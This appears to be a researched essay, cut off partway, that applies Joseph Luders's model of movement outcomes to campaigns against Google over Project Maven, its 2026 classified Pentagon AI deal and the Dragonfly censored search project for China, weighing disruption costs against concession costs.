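# When tech companies give in to campaigns: side businesses, core revenue and AI model releases

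## The claim, and a model of when companies give in

Technology companies face campaigns over what they build, who buys it and what rules govern its use. Employees sign petitions, advertisers withhold spending, advocacy groups organise boycotts and legislators hold hearings. Some of these campaigns win. In 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of them signed a letter against it. Others get much less. In 2020 hundreds of companies stopped advertising on Facebook for a month, but Facebook left most of its rules unchanged.

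One explanation is that a large technology company will give in to pressure to drop a contract, product or planned business that brings in little money or makes the company look bad, but will hold out when the demand affects the products that earn most of its revenue.

That is two claims. The first is about peripheral lines, meaning products, contracts or planned businesses that supply a small share of revenue and that the main products do not depend on. The second is about toxic lines, which harm a company's reputation with staff, customers or officials out of proportion to what they earn. A small contract that thousands of employees hate is both peripheral and toxic, so a company's decision to drop it does not show which property mattered. A large business with a terrible reputation would be more informative, because the company would keep it if size mattered more and drop it if reputation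 did.

Both claims are hypotheses drawn from the cases themselves. Anyone could have formed them by watching Google in 2018 and Facebook in 2020, so those two episodes are weak evidence for them. Later cases, and cases that are hard to fit to the claims, are better tests.

The answer matters a lot for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Campaigners now ask them to test, restrict, delay or cancel their flagship models, the most capable ones they sell or are about to sell widely. These models are core business for an AI lab, so the claim, taken at face value, implies that such demands will mostly fail.

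### Luders's model

Joseph Luders, a political scientist at Yeshiva University, built a more general model from the American civil rights movement, starting with how Southern businesses responded to it. In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (Luders 2010), he asks why the targets of a movement give in to its demands, and he focuses on the target and what it stands to lose. Earlier researchers had mostly compared movements, such as violent ones with nonviolent ones, or had looked at outside circumstances and allies, and their results often contradicted each other.

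The model rests on two quantities. Disruption cost is what a target expects to lose if it refuses and the campaign continues, such as sales lost to a boycott. Concession cost is what it expects to lose by doing what campaigners ask. For a Southern shopkeeper in 1960, the main concession cost was the white customers who might refuse to use a desegregated store. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders gets by combining the two:

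| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses, and keeps refusing |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The labels describe a target's response to one demand, not its general character. Luders (2012), in *Patterns of Regional Change*, argues that each bundle of demands and tactics imposes its own combination of costs, so the same city government or company can accommodate one demand and resist another.

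Luders's case studies illustrate most of the grid, though matching them to its boxes takes some inference. The lunch counters of Greensboro, North Carolina, ended up as accommodators. Four students began a sit-in there on February 1, 1960, and the downtown counters desegregated on July 25, according to *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015). Protesters occupied the seats, which stopped the counters from doing normal business. Desegregation took almost six months, which suggests that the owners also feared conceding, at least at first.

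Greenwood, Mississippi, is an example of a resister. Voter registration drives there met with what Luders calls "stunning defeat". The model accounts for this because a registration drive does not close shops, while white officials who let Black residents vote could expect to lose much of their hold on local government. Similar drives in Atlanta succeeded, so the tactic alone cannot explain the result.

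The New Orleans schools are an example of a vacillator. Activists demanded desegregation, white opponents mobilised against it in large numbers, and a long struggle produced only token changes.

The conformer is harder to picture because it faces little pressure and has little at stake. Chain stores in towns that had no sit-ins come close, though Luders doesn't use this example. Stories of Struggle's *Sit-Ins And Boycotts* records that in May 1960 the president of F. W. Woolworth told stockholders that its stores would keep to "local customs". Those customs then began to change, and by August merchants had agreed to desegregate lunch counters in Nashville, Winston-Salem, Greensboro and 27 more Southern cities. Biggs and Andrews note that counters in some cities desegregated without any local protest. A conformer can therefore do what campaigners want without facing a campaign of its own,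 once enough of its neighbours have done so.

The same protest can cost one business far more than another. The Atlanta Fed (2017) describes a long struggle over racial policy in Birmingham, Alabama, between the city's industrialists and a more moderate camp that included retailers and real estate developers. A department store loses money whenever its customers stay at home, while a steel mill has no lunch counter to occupy and sells mostly to buyers elsewhere. When students at nearby Miles College organised a boycott of the department stores, they claimed it was 80 percent effective among Black residents, according to Time's *The South*. One white merchant declined to discuss the figure and asked only "how the hell to get out of it".

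A larger campaign followed in 1963. Five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches cost Birmingham businesses millions in sales, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, and the real estate magnate Sidney Smyer led the city's business elite in agreeing to integrate. "I'm still a segregationist," Smyer said that May. This is a clear example of the model, because the protests changed Smyer's actions but not his beliefs.

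Targets also have to guess what everyone else will do. Luders (2010), in *Local Struggles*, counts the expected action, or inaction, of third parties as part of both costs. Biggs and Andrews give several examples. In Austin, Texas, the managers of the Woolworth and Kress chain stores would not desegregate unless locally owned shops joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores desegregated their counters at the same time, on a trial basis and with no press coverage beforehand. White customers who objected then had fewer other places to shop, so conceding presumably hurt each store less than if it had acted alone. In Albany, Georgia, some businesses tried to concede, but the city commission blocked them.

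Officials can also add to the disruption cost. Luders (2012), in *Federal Responses to Civil Rights Mobilization*, argues that researchers have concentrated on protests and dramatic violence and paid too little attention to conventional political leverage. On that view, the disruption cost should include a legislator's credible threat as well as a picket line.

### Wrong forecasts and strong convictions

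The costs in the model are expected costs, and Southern business owners who held out against desegregation badly overestimated theirs. Wright's *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* calls this a paradox, because downtown business communities believed that segregation maximised their profits, yet desegregation turned out to be extremely good for business. *Stories of Struggle* reports that after the agreements of summer 1960, the Southern Regional Council found that none of the cities had recorded violence or a loss of business.

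This makes the model harder to test but doesn't refute it, since the model only assumes that targets act on what they expect. When a company refuses, outsiders usually can't see the forecast behind its decision. If they infer from the refusal itself that the company expected the concession to be expensive, the model fits every outcome and explains none of them. The estimate of the cost has to come from somewhere other than the decision, such as the company's accounts, the terms of the contract or what executives said beforehand.

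A second difficulty is that some people will accept heavy losses for a conviction. Turner and De Fazio applied the model to Northern Ireland in late 1968, when a civil rights movement was demanding fair access to public housing and "one man, one vote" in local elections. The unionist government feared losing its loyalist voters if it gave way. If it refused, it faced more marches and possible intervention from London, where Prime Minister Harold Wilson threatened to withdraw funding and impose universal suffrage. Either choice risked serious harm, so the model predicts vacillation, and most of the cabinet vacillated. The government kept a ban on marches in Derry, and on November 22 it announced a five-point plan that dealt with housing allocation and abolished the extra vote for companies but left out universal suffrage.

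William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced the same two pressures as the rest of the cabinet but did not vacillate. He opposed the movement throughout and lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to include ideological and emotional costs. They allow that Craig may have been calculating after all, since his hard line later helped him lead a loyalist movement outside the government. But that explanation seems a little too convenient, and the model would still have wrongly predicted his conduct as a minister. A founder who controls a company's votes and cares about a product for its own sake could depart from the model in much the same way.

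### The decision rule

Biggs and Andrews summarise the condition for success in Luders's account: a movement has to make the costs of disruption outweigh the costs of concession. Write D for the disruption cost that a company expects and C for the concession cost that it expects. The company concedes when

D > C

Because both are expectations, an uncertain loss counts at its size multiplied by its probability.

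The claim about technology companies concerns C alone. C is small for a peripheral line because the company has little revenue to lose. Toxicity also lowers C, because a company that drops an embarrassing business loses the revenue but also sheds the embarrassment, and C may even be negative. (Embarrassment that exists only because of the campaign, and would fade once the campaign stopped, belongs in D and should not also be counted in C.) Neither half of the claim includes any estimate of how much damage the campaigners can do. C alone would determine the outcome if D were about the same in every campaign, but even within Birmingham, retailers and industrialists had very different exposure to protest.

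An invented example shows how wrong the claim can be. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion a year, including $20 million, or 0.02 percent, from a contract with a border agency. For simplicity, assume that the only loss from giving up any business is its revenue. Several hundred employees object to the contract, and management expects the dispute to cost $5 million a year in resignations and recruitment. D is $5 million and C is $20 million, so the company keeps the contract.

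The same company earns $4 billion a year by targeting advertisements at teenagers. A regulator demands that it stop and threatens to shut it out of a separate market where it earns $30 billion. Management puts the chance that the regulator will follow through at 25 percent. D is therefore $7.5 billion and C is $4 billion, so the company gives up the advertisements, a business two hundred times the size of the one it kept in the previous example. It would have refused if management had put the chance below the break-even probability of 4 divided by 30, or about 13 percent.

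A small business line can also be expensive to give up for reasons its own revenue doesn't show. Suppose the border agency also spends $1 billion a year on the company's other services, and there is a one in ten chance that it would take all of that elsewhere if the company cancelled the contract. That adds an expected loss of $100 million, raising C from $20 million to $120 million. Management may also worry that one successful petition will encourage the next, a real cost that nobody outside the company can estimate.

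### Two meanings of "core revenue"

Core revenue is the income from the products that supply most of a company's sales or that its valuation depends on. When someone says that a campaign puts core revenue at stake, they may mean that the pressure threatens it or that meeting the demand would reduce it. Revenue threatened by the pressure is part of D and strengthens the case for conceding, while revenue lost by meeting the demand is part of C and makes the company more likely to refuse.

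The statement that companies protect their core revenue predicts nothing by itself, because a company protects that revenue both when it gives in to a boycott of its main product and when it refuses to change that product.

A campaign can threaten a company's core revenue through the pressure it applies or through what it demands. An advertiser boycott of a social network directly threatens the network's core revenue, but the demand might be for a change in the rules on hateful posts, and how much that change would cost is a separate question. A staff petition against a small military contract may not threaten core revenue in either way. Cancelling a flagship model would cost an AI lab core revenue even if the campaigners demanding it had no means of hurting the lab. Birmingham's department stores faced both threats, because the boycott took away sales to Black customers and the owners feared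 that desegregation would take away sales to white ones.

The claim is definite only if it uses the meaning that belongs to C. On this reading, companies resist when doing what campaigners ask would itself cost them core revenue.

### Questions for each case

Five questions make the cases comparable.

- What share of revenue did the business supply when the company made its decision? Later figures can mislead, because a business may have grown or collapsed since.
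- How much did the company expect it to grow? A product that has not launched yet earns nothing and may still account for much of what investors think the company is worth. A small government contract may be a way into a much larger market.
- Who applied the pressure? Staff can leave, advertisers can stop buying, and officials can block a sale or open an investigation. Statistical studies of boycotts and protest estimate average effects, but D in a particular case depends on which of these people were angry and what they could do about it.
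- What did the company concede? Activists won school desegregation in Atlanta with relative ease and in New Orleans only after a long fight, and yet Luders finds that the schools of both cities changed only in token ways. A company can likewise end one contract and go on selling much the same service to the same customer.
- Did the concession last? A reversal is the later undoing of a concession, whether the company announces it or quietly changes a policy.

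The decision rule gives a reason to expect reversals, because a company can recalculate D and C every year. D usually falls once campaigners have won and moved on, while C may rise if the market for the abandoned product grows. Smyer was still a segregationist when he agreed to integrate, so his own opinions would have given him little reason to keep the agreement if the pressure had lifted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 took that choice away from business owners in the South, but a technology company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

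## Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. It began in April 2017, when the Pentagon's 1,100 drones were producing vast amounts of video for human analysts to sort through. Image-recognition models trained on such video can mark vehicles and people on the screen so analysts know where to look. At first, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme.

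Google won part of the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company. The Intercept (2018) reported that this arrangement hid Google's role from the public. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist of the cloud business, calling the subject "red meat to the media". Li feared that stories about AI weapons would damage the "Humanistic AI" image Google Cloud was building. Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, warned that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested that Google announce it first. These worries came six months before any staff protest, so at least part of the embarrassment came from the work itself, and Google could expect to end that part by leaving the project.

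Google had not announced its work on Project Maven when Gizmodo reported it on March 6, 2018. Over the next three months, more than 4,000 employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take Google out of "the business of war", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). About a dozen employees resigned, with published counts ranging from "nearly a dozen" in The Intercept to at least 13 in TechSpot. More than 700 academics signed a letter supporting the employees.

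Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended the work on Project Maven as "non-offensive" in March 2018. By mid-April, Google was reportedly drafting ethical principles (Meyer, 2018, *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury*). On June 1, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

The principles followed within days. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner quotes the wording in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) when describing a later, less successful campaign inside Google's main AI lab.

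Google's concession was real but limited. It worked on Maven until the contract ended, and people who knew of the decision told The Intercept that the company had not promised to give up other military AI work. In 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over and would run some of the workloads on Google's ordinary cloud servers, according to an email The Intercept obtained. Kraus reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Maven grew into a Palantir platform that every branch of the US armed forces now uses.

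### How small was the contract?

Greene told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million, but Black wrote in a September 2017 email that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected yearly revenue. VentureBeat reported up to $250 million "in the coming years", and Bloomberg wrote that executives expected the deal to top $250 million, which both sound like totals. The figure in the email is "per year", so The Intercept is right that it is annual, but it is unclear whether it refers to Google's revenue or the whole programme. "Spend is budgeted" sounds like the Pentagon's budget for the programme, and Black had just separated the size of the deal from Google's share. If Google had kept the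 same 50 to 60 percent, a $250 million programme would have brought it $125 million to $150 million a year. That is a guess from one hurried sentence, but it suggests treating $250 million as a ceiling on Google's expected yearly revenue.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $136.8 billion in 2018. Against that:

| Reading of the figures | Amount per year | Share of Alphabet's 2018 revenue |
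|---|---|---|
| $9 million, all earned in one year | $9 million | 0.007% |
| $15 million over 18 months | $10 million | 0.007% |
| $250 million in total, if spread over five years | $50 million | 0.04% |
| 50–60% of a $250 million yearly programme | $125–150 million | 0.09–0.11% |
| $250 million a year, all to Google | $250 million | 0.18% |

Alphabet took in $9 million roughly every 35 minutes that year, and $250 million every 16 hours, so Maven was peripheral to the company whichever figure is used. It would have mattered more to Google Cloud, which had revenue of about $5.8 billion in 2018. A contract worth $250 million a year would have been over 4 percent of Cloud's sales, which may help explain why the sales team was much keener on the deal than the rest of the company.

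### Maven as a way into larger contracts

The table leaves out what Maven might have led to. Black said the programme was "directly related" to a memo about moving the Pentagon to the cloud. The Intercept took this to mean the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. People who spoke to Bloomberg said cloud executives saw Maven as leverage for winning such contracts. Another benefit was that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed for government cloud work, which Black called "priceless".

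A prospect like this belongs in the concession cost, weighted by its probability. If, for illustration, staying in Maven had raised Google's chance of winning JEDI by ten percentage points, that would have been worth $100 million a year in expected revenue, ten times what the Maven contract paid. Most of the expected revenue Google gave up by leaving could therefore have been from contracts it had not yet won.

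Google's chance of winning was probably low, though. Bloomberg described Google as a long shot even before the protests, because Microsoft, IBM and Oracle had more experience with the older systems that large agencies run on. The protests hurt its chances further, and one senior defence official called Google's internal ambivalence "baggage".

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the JEDI competition, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. Alex Turner presents the withdrawal as a result of the principles, which would mean that Google gave up a chance at $10 billion to keep a promise it had made four months earlier. But the lack of certifications suggests that Google would have struggled to win anyway. A company gives up little by leaving a competition it would probably lose, so the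 withdrawal isn't evidence of what Google would have done with a large contract it expected to win.

Even JEDI would have been peripheral to Alphabet's revenue. At a billion dollars a year, it would have equaled 0.7 percent of Alphabet's 2018 sales, though about 17 percent of Google Cloud's. Maven was therefore peripheral even if it was a way into larger contracts, but $9 million is far less than Google expected to lose by dropping it.

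### The return to the Pentagon

Google was soon looking for more military work. According to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019), Walker said in November 2019 that the company already had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and deepfake detection, and called the public belief that it opposed national security work "frustrating". Google still ruled out work on weapons. Carpenter (2021) reported in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again* that by 2021 the company wanted to return to the cloud project it had abandoned. In December 2022 it won a share of JEDI's successor, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability.

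None of this openly broke the 2018 pledge. On February 4, 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google removed it. The new principles no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance, and the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the announcement, later told an interviewer that nothing had changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner replies that a company can talk itself out of a test like that whenever the benefits look large. Turner's argument is stronger, because Google reversed its position when it dropped the list of things it would not build.

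Larger deals followed in 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other AI companies. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its three million staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. The Alphabet Workers Union objected in its *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025), without visible effect.

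In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept broader contract terms allowing "any lawful use", according to Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind. In late February, Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis referred it to policy staff, and Turner never heard what they decided.

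On April 27 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject the classified deal. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They went further than Turner and asked Google to refuse all classified work, because it cannot see how anyone uses its models on a closed military network. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day as an amendment to an existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

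The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). Under one clause, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the "should not" wording does not legally bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

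Management did not give in, and told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to one DeepMind researcher.

### Why the outcomes differed

If companies give up small or embarrassing business under pressure, Google should have conceded again. The 2025 award was worth at most $200 million, or 0.05 percent of Alphabet's revenue of more than $400 billion that year. Even the entire $9 billion cloud programme would have been only about 2 percent if Google had received it all in one year. The work was also still embarrassing, at least to the staff who warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation. The value of the classified amendment is not public, but nothing suggests that it approaches core revenue. Something other than the share of revenue must explain the different result.

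The market is one possible explanation for Google's return to military work. The latest Pentagon budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus, though much of that would buy hardware that Google doesn't make. In 2018 Google was still hoping to enter the market, but by 2026 it had a place in the cloud programme and its models were on GenAI.mil. Missing the deadline in the January memo would have put that business at risk. The market is also the only one of these explanations that covers the whole return, which began in 2019.

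In March 2026 the New York Times, as Alex Turner quotes it, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and worried that it might "bow out again". A second withdrawal would have confirmed that worry, so the first concession gave Google more to lose by conceding again.

Weaker staff leverage would have made protests less disruptive to Google. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have left tech workers with less influence. The drop in petition signatures, from 4,000 in 2018 to about 1,000 in 2026, overstates the change, because the first campaign had almost three months to build before management decided, whereas Google signed the second deal on the day the letter became public. The 2018 demand was also easier to meet, since Google could let the contract expire, while in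 2026 it would have had to refuse a customer outright.

Alex Turner thought Google might change course to keep a few people it could not easily replace, above all Dean, but would not miss 100 research engineers. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but there is no public sign that he threatened to leave over Google's own deal. He left in August 2026 to found a startup, although Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him. Nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon, so Turner's theory remains untested.

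Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 Alex Turner understood that Google frowned on organising in large channels, so he noted which colleagues put a heart on posts in a DeepMind discussion channel and contacted them privately. Some staff did not know about the deal or the letter. All this probably reduced the number of signatures, but secrecy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, since Google had hidden Maven as well. The press exposed the Maven contract in 2018, when it had a year left to run and staff could still affect what happened next.

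Rivals including OpenAI and xAI had already signed Pentagon deals by April 2026, which made Google harder to single out. The Nashville stores that desegregated together protected themselves in much the same way. After its own deal, Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium", as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported. The rivals' deals also left unhappy employees with fewer places to go and weakened the argument that a refusal would keep AI out of military hands. However, Google left Project Maven in 2018 even though, as researchers complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts.

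The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused similar terms. A penalty like that could drive away customers far outside the contract in dispute, and it must have made refusal look much more dangerous than it had in 2018, when Google had seen nothing comparable. But Google was moving towards these terms before the penalty. It had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, and on February 26, before Anthropic's deadline expired, Turner posted a message citing reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified Pentagon work. The threats against Anthropic had been in the news for weeks by then, so fear may have influenced even that decision.

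Google seems to have come back mainly because of the growing market and its own place in it. The treatment of Anthropic probably settled any remaining doubt about the classified terms, and a weakened staff could not put enough pressure on the company to outweigh either factor. How much each contributed is a guess, because no internal emails like those of 2017 have come out for 2026.

A smaller decision supports this reading. On February 11, 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after submitting one of the successful entries. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News, as quoted by Alex Turner, found records of an internal ethics review. So Google would still drop a small, plainly weapons-related project when it could keep the rest of its Pentagon business.

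### Since the signing

On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users by June, up from 80,000 at its launch. Gemini was the only chatbot on the platform until ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Their addition should make Google easier to replace if it ever withdraws.

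Staff have continued to leave. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, quit in October over the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI, according to 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

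Google answered that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, in line with its AI principles. On October 20, the day before the BBC report, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, shared a stage with the chief executive of Google Cloud at the company's public-sector conference. The agreement was still in force in late October 2026, and Google had announced no change to its terms.

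## Google's censored search project for China

On August 1, 2018, two months after Google told its cloud staff that it would leave Project Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was building a search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Most Google employees learned of the project from the press. Dragonfly was a phone app that would hide content the Chinese government bans. Google had run a censored search site in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew it, citing limits on free speech and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. Since then the Great Firewall, the state's filtering system, has kept most people in China from using Google search.

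### How far the project had got

Google began work on the project in spring 2017. By the time of the leak, it had built several Android versions of the app and shown the app to Chinese officials, and it could have launched the app in six to nine months if Beijing approved. The app would drop banned websites, such as Wikipedia and the BBC, from the first page of results and display a notice that some results might be missing. It would return nothing for the most sensitive searches. The prototype's blacklist included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize".

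To find out which websites to remove, engineers used 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google bought in 2008. Searches typed there went to Baidu, China's dominant search engine, but Google apparently stored them first. The engineers sampled these searches, looked at the sites Google would list for them, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether the Great Firewall blocked each site. That gave them a list of thousands of sites to block.

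The app would also have tracked its users. The Intercept (2018) described a memo by a Google engineer the company had asked to work on the app. Users would have to log in, and the app would store their searches, location, IP address and the links they clicked. The prototype also tied searches to a phone number. The data would be stored in Taiwan, but a Chinese partner company would have "unilateral access" to it. Chinese security agencies can demand data from companies in China, so they could have traced a search for a banned phrase to the person who made it.

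Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly. About 300 had worked on it, most of them full time, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018). Sergey Brin, the co-founder who had argued for leaving China in 2010, told staff that he hadn't known about it either.

Pichai told employees in August that the work was exploratory. But on July 18, two weeks before the leak, search chief Ben Gomes had told the Dragonfly team that he hoped to launch in six to nine months. He also said they should have something ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". Gomes's version is more believable because he was speaking privately to people who knew the state of the project.

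### Who put pressure on Google

About 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter by mid-August, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Google employees protest secret work on censored search engine for China* (2018). They asked for a part in ethics reviews, outside representatives and published assessments of controversial projects, but did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. The count later passed 1,700. An open letter on November 27 demanded cancellation, and 445 employees had signed it by the next day, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). So fewer employees opposed Dragonfly than had opposed Maven, and about 500 signed a rival letter in favour of the project, as 9to5Google reported.

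Fewer people resigned, too. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who left on August 31, believed that about five employees had quit over Dragonfly, and was surprised that there were not more. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company’s Secretive China Search Project* described a list of seven who had left over a lack of corporate transparency.

Fourteen human rights groups asked Google to cancel the project in an open letter that Human Rights Watch (2018) published on August 28. Google replied in October. In December, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) published a second letter, in which more than 50 groups complained that the reply had not addressed their concerns. Amnesty International held protests outside Google offices in eight cities. These groups had no contracts or labour to withdraw, so they depended on persuading employees, users and legislators who could hurt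 the company more directly.

Politicians from both parties in Washington opposed the project. Six senators wrote to Pichai on August 3, asking among other things whether Google would give Chinese authorities the search histories of individual users (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google’s Reported Plan*, 2018). Pichai answered none of their specific questions. Sixteen lawmakers sent another letter in September. On October 4, Vice President Mike Pence said that Google should "immediately end development" of the app, though Fleishman (2018) notes in *White House to Google* that he said it almost in passing. The senators' letter threatened no penalty, but Google had good reason to worry about angering people who could regulate its main business.

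Google's own privacy reviewers had objected to Dragonfly much earlier. Every new Google product has to pass a privacy review, and in January 2017 the company assigned Dragonfly's to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been there for 14 years. Zunger warned in a report that Google would have to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it hard or impossible to refuse government requests. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's China operations, wanted the review to be a formality, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Senior leaders met to discuss Dragonfly that June, but nobody told Zunger or the security team about the meeting. Zunger left Google soon afterwards.

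### How the project ended

The reviewers had more success after the leak. In August 2018 they learned from The Intercept that Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches from 265.com. Google's privacy staff are supposed to review any analysis of people's searches, but nobody had asked them to review this one. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from using the data.

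The ban probably came in the autumn of 2018, though The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) gives no exact date. The dispute began in mid-August, and on December 17 the article reported that the teams had been told "in recent weeks" to use other data. They switched to searches made in Chinese from countries such as the United States and Malaysia. People there search for different things, which made it nearly impossible to refine the results for users in China. One Google source said that losing the original data had "stopped progress". Google moved several groups of engineers to projects for India, Brazil and other markets, and two sources told The Intercept in December that work on Dragonfly had effectively ended.

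The privacy and security teams on Dragonfly had six to eight members in 2017. Privacy staff probably did more to stop development than the 1,400 people who signed the first letter, because they could take away data the project needed. But they learned about that data only because of the leak, and without the public outcry, executives might have sidelined them again, as they had in 2017.

Some employees doubted that the project was over. TechSpot (2019) reported that they watched Google's code repositories and counted about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, and that Google dismissed this as "wholly inaccurate speculation". Engineers also change code when they are shutting a project down, so the count does not show whether the project was continuing.

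On July 16, 2019, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, told a Senate hearing that Google had ended the project: "Yes, we have terminated that" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). BuzzFeed News pointed out at the time that Google had not publicly used the word "terminated" before. Campaigners had the change they wanted, but when asked whether this ruled out a censored search app in the future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no plans for one.

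### Present and prospective revenue

A company that drops a business with paying customers gives up present revenue, and it can look up the amount in its accounts. Dropping an unlaunched product gives up prospective revenue, which is a forecast. Its contribution to the concession cost is roughly

C = p × R − K

where R is the revenue the product would earn if it succeeded, p is the chance of that, and K is what the company would still have to spend on building and running it. Money already spent doesn't count, because the company cannot get it back either way.

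Dragonfly earned no revenue at the time. Ending it also did not affect Google's revenue from Chinese companies, which bought its advertisements to reach customers abroad and sold Android phones overseas. An estimate in Fortune (2018) put Google's revenue from those phones as high as $10 billion a year.

R could have been large. The research firm iResearch expected search advertising in China to be worth $16.6 billion in 2018 and $23 billion in 2020, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why China’s search engine market is so attractive to Google*. China Internet Watch gave a lower figure of $14 billion for 2018. Google's possible share is harder to estimate. It had 33 percent of Chinese search revenue before it left in 2010, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence note quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Google could give Baidu a serious run for its money in China*, but by 2018 Baidu had 81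 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Google Eyes Return, but Do Chinese Want it Back?* (2018). Using iResearch's figures:

| Google's share of the market | Revenue in 2018 | As a share of Alphabet's 2018 revenue | Revenue in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 billion | 1.2% | $2.3 billion |
| 33%, as before 2010 | $5.5 billion | 4.0% | $7.6 billion |
| 81%, the same as Baidu | $13.5 billion | 9.9% | $18.6 billion |

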